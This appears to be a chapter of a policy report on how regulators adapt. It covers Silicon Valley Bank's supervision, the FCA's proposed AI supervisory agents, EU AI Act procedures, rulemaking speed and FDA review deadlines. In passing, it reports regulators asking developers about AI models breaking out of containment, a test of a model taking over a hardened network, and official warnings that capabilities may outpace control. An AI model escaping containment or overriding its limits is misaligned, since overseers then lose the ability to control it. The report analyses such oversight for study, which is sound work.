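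The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks after the bank failed. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings about its safety and soundness, around three times the average for similar banks.

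In November 2021 supervisors sent the bank six findings about how it managed liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors on demand. In May 2022 they sent three more about governance and risk management. In August they lowered its rating for governance and controls and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, a formal agreement to correct the problems. The bank failed seven months later, before supervisors had delivered the memorandum.

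Examiners took even longer to issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk, which caused much of the damage. They had noted deficiencies in three successive annual examinations but issued a finding only in November 2022. They were planning to downgrade the bank's rating for that risk when the bank collapsed. The bank had responded to a warning from its own model in April 2022 by changing the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller.

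Barr's review attributed the slowness partly to a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and looked for consensus before acting. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required either. The move to stricter supervision was also slow: the bank joined the large-bank category in early 2021 but did not receive its first full rating there until August 2022, when it was already in trouble.

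An organisation that investigates itself may go easy on its own mistakes, and Michelle Bowman, another governor, called for an independent inquiry. The review is more credible where it criticises the supervisors than where it blames the lighter approach introduced by Barr's predecessor, since Barr took office only in July 2022 and favoured stricter rules. The dates and the number of open findings don't depend on that dispute. By the standards of dynamic capabilities theory, the Federal Reserve's sensing was imperfect but good enough to justify action, and its seizing was far too slow.

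### The Mills Review's plan for AI-enabled supervision

In July 2026 the FCA published a plan to give supervisors much faster tools. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA's board, examines how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Sheldon Mills, a departing senior FCA official, drew on 140 written submissions. He counted more than 20 new frontier models since he began the review in late 2025.

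He begins with a risk that supervisors can't see by examining one firm at a time. Suppose twenty lenders use the same AI model to assess loan applications, and an update makes it slightly more likely to reject self-employed applicants. Each lender notices a change too small to investigate. Only somebody who can compare all twenty would find the pattern, and by the time periodic reports revealed it, thousands of people might have been refused loans.

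Mills recommends that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model". AI agents would sort firms' submissions, check evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and look for unusual patterns across firms in near real time. An agent could recommend an action, or prepare one for a supervisor to approve, but Mills says the FCA should not build agents that act continuously while people only watch. Human supervisors would remain responsible for decisions on intervention and enforcement.

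This limit may protect less than it seems to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually stop exercising judgement and approve everything. A supervisor who has to sign dozens of drafts in a morning could easily do this. The FCA could test for it by occasionally including a draft with a deliberate mistake. It would also have to monitor which models its agents ran on, because if the FCA and the banks used the same model, a faulty update could impair both at once.

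The proposal also depends on firms supplying timely, structured data, which the audit trail had trouble obtaining. Mills suggests a phased introduction, starting with the biggest risks, and expects smaller firms to need simpler arrangements or more time. The history of MIDAS suggests starting with the tools that need the least new reporting. Mills's list includes some of these, such as monitoring complaints across firms and scanning financial promotions for misleading claims.

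Faster detection would have done little for Silicon Valley Bank, because its supervisors already had a long list of findings. Mills writes that the model depends less on technology than on how supervision adapts, and he wants supervision, policy, intelligence and enforcement staff to coordinate so that a finding leads quickly to action. But he gives much more detail about what the agents would detect than about how soon a supervisor would have to act.

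The FCA has responded cautiously, presenting all seven of the review's recommendations as matters for its board and executive to consider rather than committing to carry them out. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* states that the FCA will review within three to six months which activities it regulates, but Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* describes this as a recommendation, which fits the FCA's own wording better. Either way, the deadline concerns which activities the FCA regulates, not the supervisory agents.

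### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson, from MIDAS, is that an AI oversight body can start with information available without new legal powers, such as open-weight models, published test results and commercial reports on cyberattacks. It will miss whatever developers keep private, as MIDAS misses the full path of an order, but it can begin within months and will learn what to ask for when it later seeks a reporting law.

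Such a law would apply to fewer companies than the audit trail, which required thousands of trading firms to change their systems. The EU AI Office sent its first information requests to a little over 30 companies, and only some of those build the most advanced models. Agreeing on a format would be harder. Every trade has a price, a quantity, a time and a code for the security, but nobody has settled what a complete record of an AI agent's work should contain. The privacy objections would also be stronger, and the volume of data would grow with the use of AI, so lawmakers should specify samples or summaries from the start. They should also decide who pays before anyone builds the database.

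The FCA's sandbox depends on licensing. A start-up accepts the FCA's conditions because it can't legally sell its product without permission, and the FCA can offer a limited permission that later becomes a full one. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't license models, so it can't offer the same incentive. Medical device and insurance regulators can run sandboxes for AI products in their fields, where companies already need their approval. A supervised trial of a general-purpose model would need either a licensing law or some other benefit that developers want.

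No AI oversight body supervises developers the way the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. The Federal Reserve had a team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank that had the legal right to examine its records and question its managers year after year. An AI regulator that sees only a developer's finished safety report might never learn that the company had relaxed a test after an unwelcome result, as the bank did with its interest-rate model. A permanent team inside each leading developer would help the regulator discover such changes, but the bank's history gives no reason to expect the team to act quickly unless someone has decided beforehand what must follow a serious finding.

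Even a team of that kind might be inspecting the wrong company. Reed and colleagues point out that a bank using an AI agent often doesn't know the underlying model's weaknesses, and the developer doesn't know how the bank will use the model. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate developers and the firms that adapt their models. Microsoft funded the research, but that gives little reason to discount the proposal, which would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

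When they act late, financial authorities can also repair more of the damage than AI regulators can. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the American government guaranteed all its deposits, and customers got their money back. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if a supervisor takes seven months to draft an agreement with the developer, the model could already be on thousands of computers.

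## Acting on findings and changing rules quickly

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and no rule required its supervisors to act on any of them by a set date. AI oversight bodies have the same gap between finding and decision, and for some it is wider because the people who make a finding can only pass it on to someone else. Even a prompt decision may achieve little if it requires a new rule, which can take weeks to years to write.

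### Who has to respond to a finding

The EU has the most formal arrangement, called a qualified alert. The EU's scientific panel can send one to the EU AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90*. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of members, so at least 31 have to agree. The alert has to describe the facts and give reasons.

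An alert strengthens the case for an investigation but does not require one. Under the text of the law on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a reply.

So far the panel seems to have had its influence less formally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that, after a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The account mentions no qualified alert. This isn't necessarily a failure, since experts who can get their questions asked by talking to officials don't need to gather 31 votes. An alert would matter most if the office were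 reluctant to act, but the office could then legally ignore it.

No regulator backs the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and its position became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. On 13 October, MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four AI companies, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Meanwhile, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's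 AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, AISI's two directors said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

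Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an agreement among G20 countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

One day is a very short response time, but the prime minister was already looking for advice when the letter arrived. He was preparing to host the G20, he had spoken to the heads of two AI companies the day before, and a government department had just suffered a cyberattack. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said that his statement came out of several conversations as well as AISI's advice. The letter may have caused his response or supplied evidence for one he had already planned.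 His announcement did not give anyone the power to delay a model.

An advisory body can have a stronger trigger than this without becoming a regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

A British version could specify in advance a test result, such as a model taking over a hardened network in most of its runs, that would give the technology secretary 14 days to decide what to do and record the reasons. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. Under such a rule, the technology secretary would have had to decide by 27 November, four days before the results were published.

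It is hard to decide how serious a finding must be before regulators can act on it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given American lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies have a fair claim to protection from arbitrary orders, but officials can rarely show that a harm is imminent while there is still time to prevent it. In the summer of 2022, for example, the Federal Reserve could not have shown that Silicon Valley Bank was about to fail.

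A single high threshold for action makes sense only if the government's only power is drastic. A government with several powers can ask questions on a modest suspicion, test a model on stronger evidence, and take it off the market only when the concern is serious and well supported. The EU's AI Act provides such a range of powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to be ready to use all of them, including market removal and fines.

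### How quickly each instrument works

If regulators' existing powers are not enough, the rules have to change. The instruments for changing them differ in how fast they work, how firmly they bind companies, and how opponents can resist them.

| Instrument | Example | Time | Does it bind companies? | How opponents can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | 3 months from consultation to publication | No, but it shows how the Commission will apply the law | Dispute its reading of the law in a later case |
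| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose models | 9 months of drafting | Only those that sign | Refuse to sign |
| Technical standard | EU standards for high-risk AI systems | Requested in May 2023, due in April 2025, late | No, but following it counts as evidence of compliance | Object in the standards bodies or in court |
| Delegated act | A change to the 10^25 threshold | 3 to 6 months after adoption | Yes | Ask Parliament or the Council to veto it, or sue |
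| Emergency rule | The 2021 US rule on workplace vaccination or testing | 8 weeks from announcement to issue | Yes, for a limited time | Sue |
| Amendment | The EU's Digital Omnibus | 8 months from proposal to entry into force | Yes | Lobby lawmakers |

A regulator can issue guidance quickly because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. For the same reason, guidance can only explain existing duties. The Commission's guidelines can explain how a company should count the computation it used in training, but they cannot lower the threshold at which the law applies.

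The code of practice is more demanding, but companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must find its own way to show that it does, and the Commission then has to assess a method it did not help design.

Technical standards turned out to be the slowest of the "soft" instruments. Committees of experts, many of them employed by the companies concerned, write European standards by consensus. Engineers can use the resulting documents, but the process suits products that change every ten years better than those that change every few months.

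Emergency rules are fast and binding, which makes them the most likely to end up in court. The US Supreme Court blocked the vaccination-or-testing rule ten weeks after the workplace safety agency issued it. Drug control offers a better model, because chemists can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result legally. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can temporarily ban a new substance after 30 days' notice. The ban lapses after two years, or three if extended, unless the government completes the full procedure by then. An AI regulator could use a similar power to require safeguards against a newly discovered ability while it gathers better evidence.

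EU food-labelling law has a fast track for delegated acts, which are binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted in an existing law. In an urgent case, the Commission's act applies at once and lapses if lawmakers object. The AI Act has no such fast track for its delegated acts.

Sunset and review clauses force someone to reconsider old rules, but they don't make new ones. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause only requires an official to reassess the rule, as telecom regulators do in periodic market reviews. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

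Sunset clauses put more pressure on lawmakers than reviews do, but a busy or divided legislature may let a useful protection expire, and opponents get a new chance to block it at each renewal. Sunsets suit emergency rules. For a lasting duty, such as incident reporting, a review with a deadline and a published response is safer.

### Changing the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can change the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations by delegated act when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date.

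Suppose the Commission starts work on changing one number in January 2027. It has to consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. If it adopts the act in May, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The new number would take effect between August and November, seven to ten months after the work began. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about four- to sevenfold in that time.

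The Commission can act more quickly on a single dangerous model. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. Lawmakers have no set period to scrutinize the decision. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

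The threshold becomes less effective as models use more computing power after release, and changing the number can't fix that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

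Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A task of 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI set in its cyber tests, takes 5 × 10^17 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the training total. A customer could allow a hundred times as many tokens without pushing the model over the threshold, because the Act counts only computation that improves a model before its deployment. If the larger allowance made the model perform like one trained with ten times the computation, it would match a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but its total under the Act would still be 9 × 10^24.

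Bengio and colleagues report that the gains from this extra computation have been particularly large on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Adding later use to the count would not help much, since it varies by customer and nobody knows it at release. The Commission could lower the threshold, but many ordinary models already exceed it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Because there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it, a better approach is to keep it as a quick first filter and classify doubtful models by testing them with a generous token allowance.

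Other assumptions in the Act can't be fixed by delegated act, so the EU would have to amend the law itself. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act treats an AI system as having clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks. But agents adapt their behaviour over long sequences of actions, and most count as AI systems under the Act, though not necessarily as high-risk ones.

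### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's first amendment to the AI Act was fast, and much of it loosened the law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Strict duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were then due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to work out how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the duties.

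The Commission first suggested starting the duties when the standards arrived, with a final date in case they never did. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This was wise, because a floating date would have given companies with employees on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts, a delay of 12 months.

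The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the original deadline. If lawmakers had missed it, companies would have faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain them.

The same amendment also tightened the law. Around the turn of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Parliament and the Council then added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems for making nude images of real people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal, compared with 75 months for the Act's response to general-purpose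 models.

The ban moved quickly partly because a bill was already going through Parliament, so no new one was needed. It was also narrow and had few open opponents. It should stay useful for a long time because it prohibits a result, however the software produces it.

More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider Omnibus package as a rollback of digital rights. Both sides had a point about the delay itself. Companies can't follow standards that don't exist, but job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than their competitors. The postponement may also teach companies to treat the next deadline as negotiable. It passed quickly because doing nothing would have immediately cost well-organised businesses money. People who would benefit from a stricter rule rarely have a similar deadline to force lawmakers to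 act.

### American limits on quick rules

American law lets a federal agency skip the usual proposal and comment period for guidance, internal procedures, and military and foreign affairs. An agency can also skip it when it has "good cause" to find that comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

These exceptions are common. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposed version, most often citing good cause. But a court can reject that justification and throw out the rule. An agency that has watched AI agents improve for two years would struggle to argue that the next improvement was unexpected. It would have a stronger case if it cited a specific new finding, such as a test result from the previous week.

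In June 2024, the Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to stretch old laws to cover new technology. Its ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, although they may take the agency's expertise into account.

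Suppose a safety agency wants to use a 1960s law about vehicle "equipment" to regulate a driving model that changes every night through software updates. Under Chevron, the agency could have called the model equipment if that was a reasonable reading of the law, and it could have changed its reading later as the technology changed. Now a court would choose the best reading, and the agency would have to follow it. For a regulator that needs to adapt, losing the freedom to reinterpret the law probably matters more than the risk of losing any one case.

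Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still get around this problem by expressly giving an agency discretion, for instance to define "frontier model" and revise the definition each year. Courts then mainly check that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a hypothetical AI law to make the point that Congress knows it cannot foresee such a technology and will leave gaps for others to fill. Since the ruling, Congress has to say clearly who fills those gaps.

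*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) calls for a federal AI commission, ideally with five members and independence from the president. Sunstein thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it independent, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected that status for most agencies. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to remove members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. A commission under presidential control might act faster than an independent one, but the next president could also reverse its rules quickly.

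In the United States, an agency that rushes out a careless rule could also lose its ability to regulate the subject at all. Congress can overturn a recent federal rule by a simple majority if the president agrees, and the agency cannot then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

### Rules that plan their own revision

Lawmakers can also build revision into a rule from the start. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied this in 2010 under the name "planned adaptation". A programme qualified if it both revised its rules when relevant new knowledge appeared and took steps to produce that knowledge. They surveyed American health, safety and environmental programmes and found that only a handful did both.

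The national air quality standards are one of the best examples. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review them every five years with advice from an outside scientific committee. When it set its first limit for very fine particles in 1997, industry attacked the two large studies behind the decision. The government promised to finish another review before it imposed costs on any area that exceeded the limit, and Congress paid for a research programme. An independent institute also reanalysed both studies and broadly confirmed their results in 2000. The agency could therefore act on disputed evidence while improving it.

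Even there, the next review was due in 2002, but the EPA didn't finish it until 2006. Environmental groups have repeatedly had to sue to make the agency meet its five-year deadlines, so a deadline seems to work best when an outsider can enforce it.

Few AI laws meet both conditions that McCray and his colleagues set. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, from January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature has to pass any change. In the UK, AISI steadily produces new knowledge, but there is no AI statute to revise. The EU comes closest because its law provides for both a scientific panel and delegated acts, but the law does not require the Commission to revise the threshold on any schedule.

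### The case against speed

The best argument against quick rules is the risk of acting on a result that nobody can repeat. How much this risk matters depends mostly on how easily the regulator can withdraw the rule. Suppose an office suspects that a new model helps attackers, and extra safeguards would cost the developer £5 million a month. If the suspicion is correct, waiting costs victims £40 million a month. Acting at once makes sense if the suspicion has more than a one-in-eight chance of being right. If it is wrong, a permanent order costs £60 million a year until someone removes it, whereas an order that lapses after six months costs £30 million at most.

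Fast rulemaking can also benefit lobbyists. A company with fifty policy staff can answer a three-week consultation, while a patients' charity or a small business may not even hear about it. During the drafting of the EU's code of practice, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had privileged access to the drafters. But lobbying happens in slow procedures too, and large companies can afford to keep taking part throughout a seven-year rulemaking. Governments can do more about unequal access than about lobbying itself. They can publish drafts and meeting records, and pay public-interest groups to take part.

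Weak accountability is a harder problem to solve. Guidance and emergency orders bypass the elected legislature, and companies may obey guidance they think is wrong because they fear an investigation. Legislation can be rushed too. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full impact assessment, so lawmakers had less evidence than usual about who would gain and lose from a change to a major law. A legislature can keep control by deciding in advance what an agency may do in an emergency, for how long, and who can veto it. That lets it debate the power without the pressure of a crisis. Courts can still review each use of the power, but in a dispute over safety they will often rule after the order has expired.

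Companies also need stable rules in order to invest. Changing reporting forms every month would waste effort and probably make the reports worse. A regulator can reduce these problems by changing routine requirements only on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, and keeping emergency powers for real emergencies.

### Rules that need less updating

Some legal rules avoid frequent revision by describing an acceptable result and leaving companies or courts to work out the details. Liability is the oldest of these. If a developer has to pay for harm caused by its carelessness, the standard of reasonable care rises as better safeguards become available, without officials having to rewrite the rules.

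Autonomous systems weaken liability, because a court normally asks whether the defendant could foresee the harm and control its cause. Reed and colleagues argue that both are harder to establish when an agent chooses how to reach a goal. Contracts can also place liability on the wrong party. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm.

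The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. A court may presume some of the required elements if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. The law will help someone injured by a faulty medical program, but it will help much less in a catastrophe where the damages exceed the developer's assets. People also can't sue until someone has been harmed.

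An outcome duty applies earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed five approaches that it thought the UK might need to combine, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974 to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and that wording has remained in use as machinery has changed. But inspectors still have to judge what is practicable in each factory, and employers still want guidance. Under an outcome duty, updates to AI rules would be made in guidance, which is faster to change than legislation, but the regulator would need enough expertise to argue with a developer about what it could have done to prevent harm.

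Independent audits leave more of that work to specialists who can change their methods every year. In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In a September letter to the US Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits nationwide.

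Auditors have a reason to please clients who choose and pay them. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories in this group then reduced their pollution.

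Illinois and any state that copies it could adopt all of these changes cheaply. Repeating an audit of an AI model is harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney, because the second auditor needs the same access to the model and to company records. Few firms are qualified, and many of them hope to work for the same developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop that the EU AI Office held on this difficulty.

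Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further by licensing private regulators. In their 2023 version, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private organisations that can show their methods achieve those results. Every developer has to buy regulation from one of these organisations and obey its rules. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and can raise money and pay salaries that a civil service can't match.

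Private regulators might also compete to be lenient, since the developers are their customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences. That works if bad results appear soon and often, as with minor software failures. If the outcome to avoid is a disaster that has never happened, strict and lax regulators could have identical records for years, and the government could tell them apart only by testing the models itself. With only three or four leading developers, withdrawing a regulator's licence might also leave a company with nobody to regulate it.

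## Evidence from drug and medical device regulators

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. None of the American, British or European AI oversight bodies has this power over general-purpose models, so a developer can release a model even if the regulator has not acted.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) explains that a drug company must submit an application with evidence that its drug is safe and effective. FDA specialists assess the chemistry, the statistics, the clinical results and the proposed label before the agency decides. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. The rules for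 medical devices are lighter. Most of the simplest devices need no application, and for many others the manufacturer only has to show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale.

All this makes the FDA a favourable case for the theory. Companies bring it much of the information that other regulators have to seek out, and it can refuse an application as a routine decision rather than an emergency measure. Weaker regulators should expect to struggle more where the FDA has struggled to keep pace, and its successes may depend on powers they don't have.

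### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients' groups had complained for years that the FDA was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and meet agreed deadlines for at least nine out of ten applications. Priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, got a six-month deadline. Other drugs got 12 months, later cut to ten.

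The bargain made drug approval much faster. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the staff reviewing new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) grew from the equivalent of about 1,300 full-time employees in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14.

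Approval times improved least for products based on the newest science. For standard drugs with an active ingredient never sold before in the United States, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. The median for biologics moved between 12 and 32 months without a clear trend, partly because there were few applications. More reviewers and a fixed decision date evidently helped the FDA do familiar work faster, but they helped less with the unfamiliar products that test a regulator's ability to adapt.

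The fee program left the FDA with less money for food safety and medical devices. To stop Congress from replacing public money with fees, the law let the agency use the fees only if it kept up its spending of public money on drug review. The FDA had trouble calculating that spending, and in seven of the first nine years it spent 3% to 10% more than the minimum. GAO also found that reviewers' workload had increased, which it thought might be contributing to less training and more resignations. In terms of dynamic capabilities theory, the FDA improved an ordinary capability while cutting back on some of the learning it would need for the next technology.

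The law's expiry date may be its most useful feature for a regulator that has to adapt. The fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA cannot easily do without the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in 1993 and 75% in 2023. Lawmakers therefore treat renewal as a must-pass bill and use it to fix other problems. The 1997 renewal set deadlines for the FDA to meet with companies during drug development, and the 2002 renewal let the agency spend fees on monitoring drugs already in use. Unlike the EPA's air quality reviews, renewals have stayed on schedule without lawsuits, because the fees stop if Congress does not act.

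Under the same arrangement, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. Patients' groups and academics can comment, but they don't pay the fees. This creates an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions favour the interests of those it regulates. The current programme expires on 30 September 2027. In August, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the proposed deal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same goals for reviewing applications. Brossi, Werner and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, expect that the renewal legislation could also change how the FDA regulates AI and medical software.

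### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA's review deadlines might have made drugs less safe. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the findings in a letter to the journal the same year.

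Carpenter then led a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), which first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the fee law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the law showed no such peak. Approvals of standard drugs bunched around month 12 when that was the deadline, and around month 10 after Congress shortened it. This shift is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

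To assess safety, the team studied drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, controlling for the disease, the year of submission, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning. If companies withdrew 2% of other drugs, the first ratio would imply that they withdrew about 12% of those approved near a deadline. One possible explanation, suggested by data on the FDA's advisory committees, is that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions of the label's warnings and how to manage the drug's risks.

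Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study had clear data errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending their agency's record, but that doesn't make their corrections wrong. Safety withdrawals are so rare that a few misclassified drugs can change the result.

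A third team avoided part of the dispute by studying dates unrelated to the fee law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in many countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). The team's findings support the idea that officials make worse decisions when they rush to meet a deadline, but they can't show how much harm the FDA's legal deadlines did.

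The deadlines certainly changed the timing of the FDA's decisions and probably made some of those decisions worse, though how much worse is unsettled. Even so, the fee law may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the benefits of faster access to drugs were equivalent to between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The first range is less certain than it looks because it is a conversion from economic gains, not a count of patients saved. A regulator could keep most of the speed and reduce rushed decisions by allowing itself a short extension when it publishes a reason. The FDA already gets up to three more months when a company submits major new information during a review.

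### Permission now, proof later

The FDA's accelerated approval programme dates from 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials to finish. It allows the agency to approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

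*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined whether these drugs were later shown to benefit patients. It followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of one drug, for more than five years. In 20 cases (43%), the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 (41%) it did not, and the other seven (15%) still had no result.

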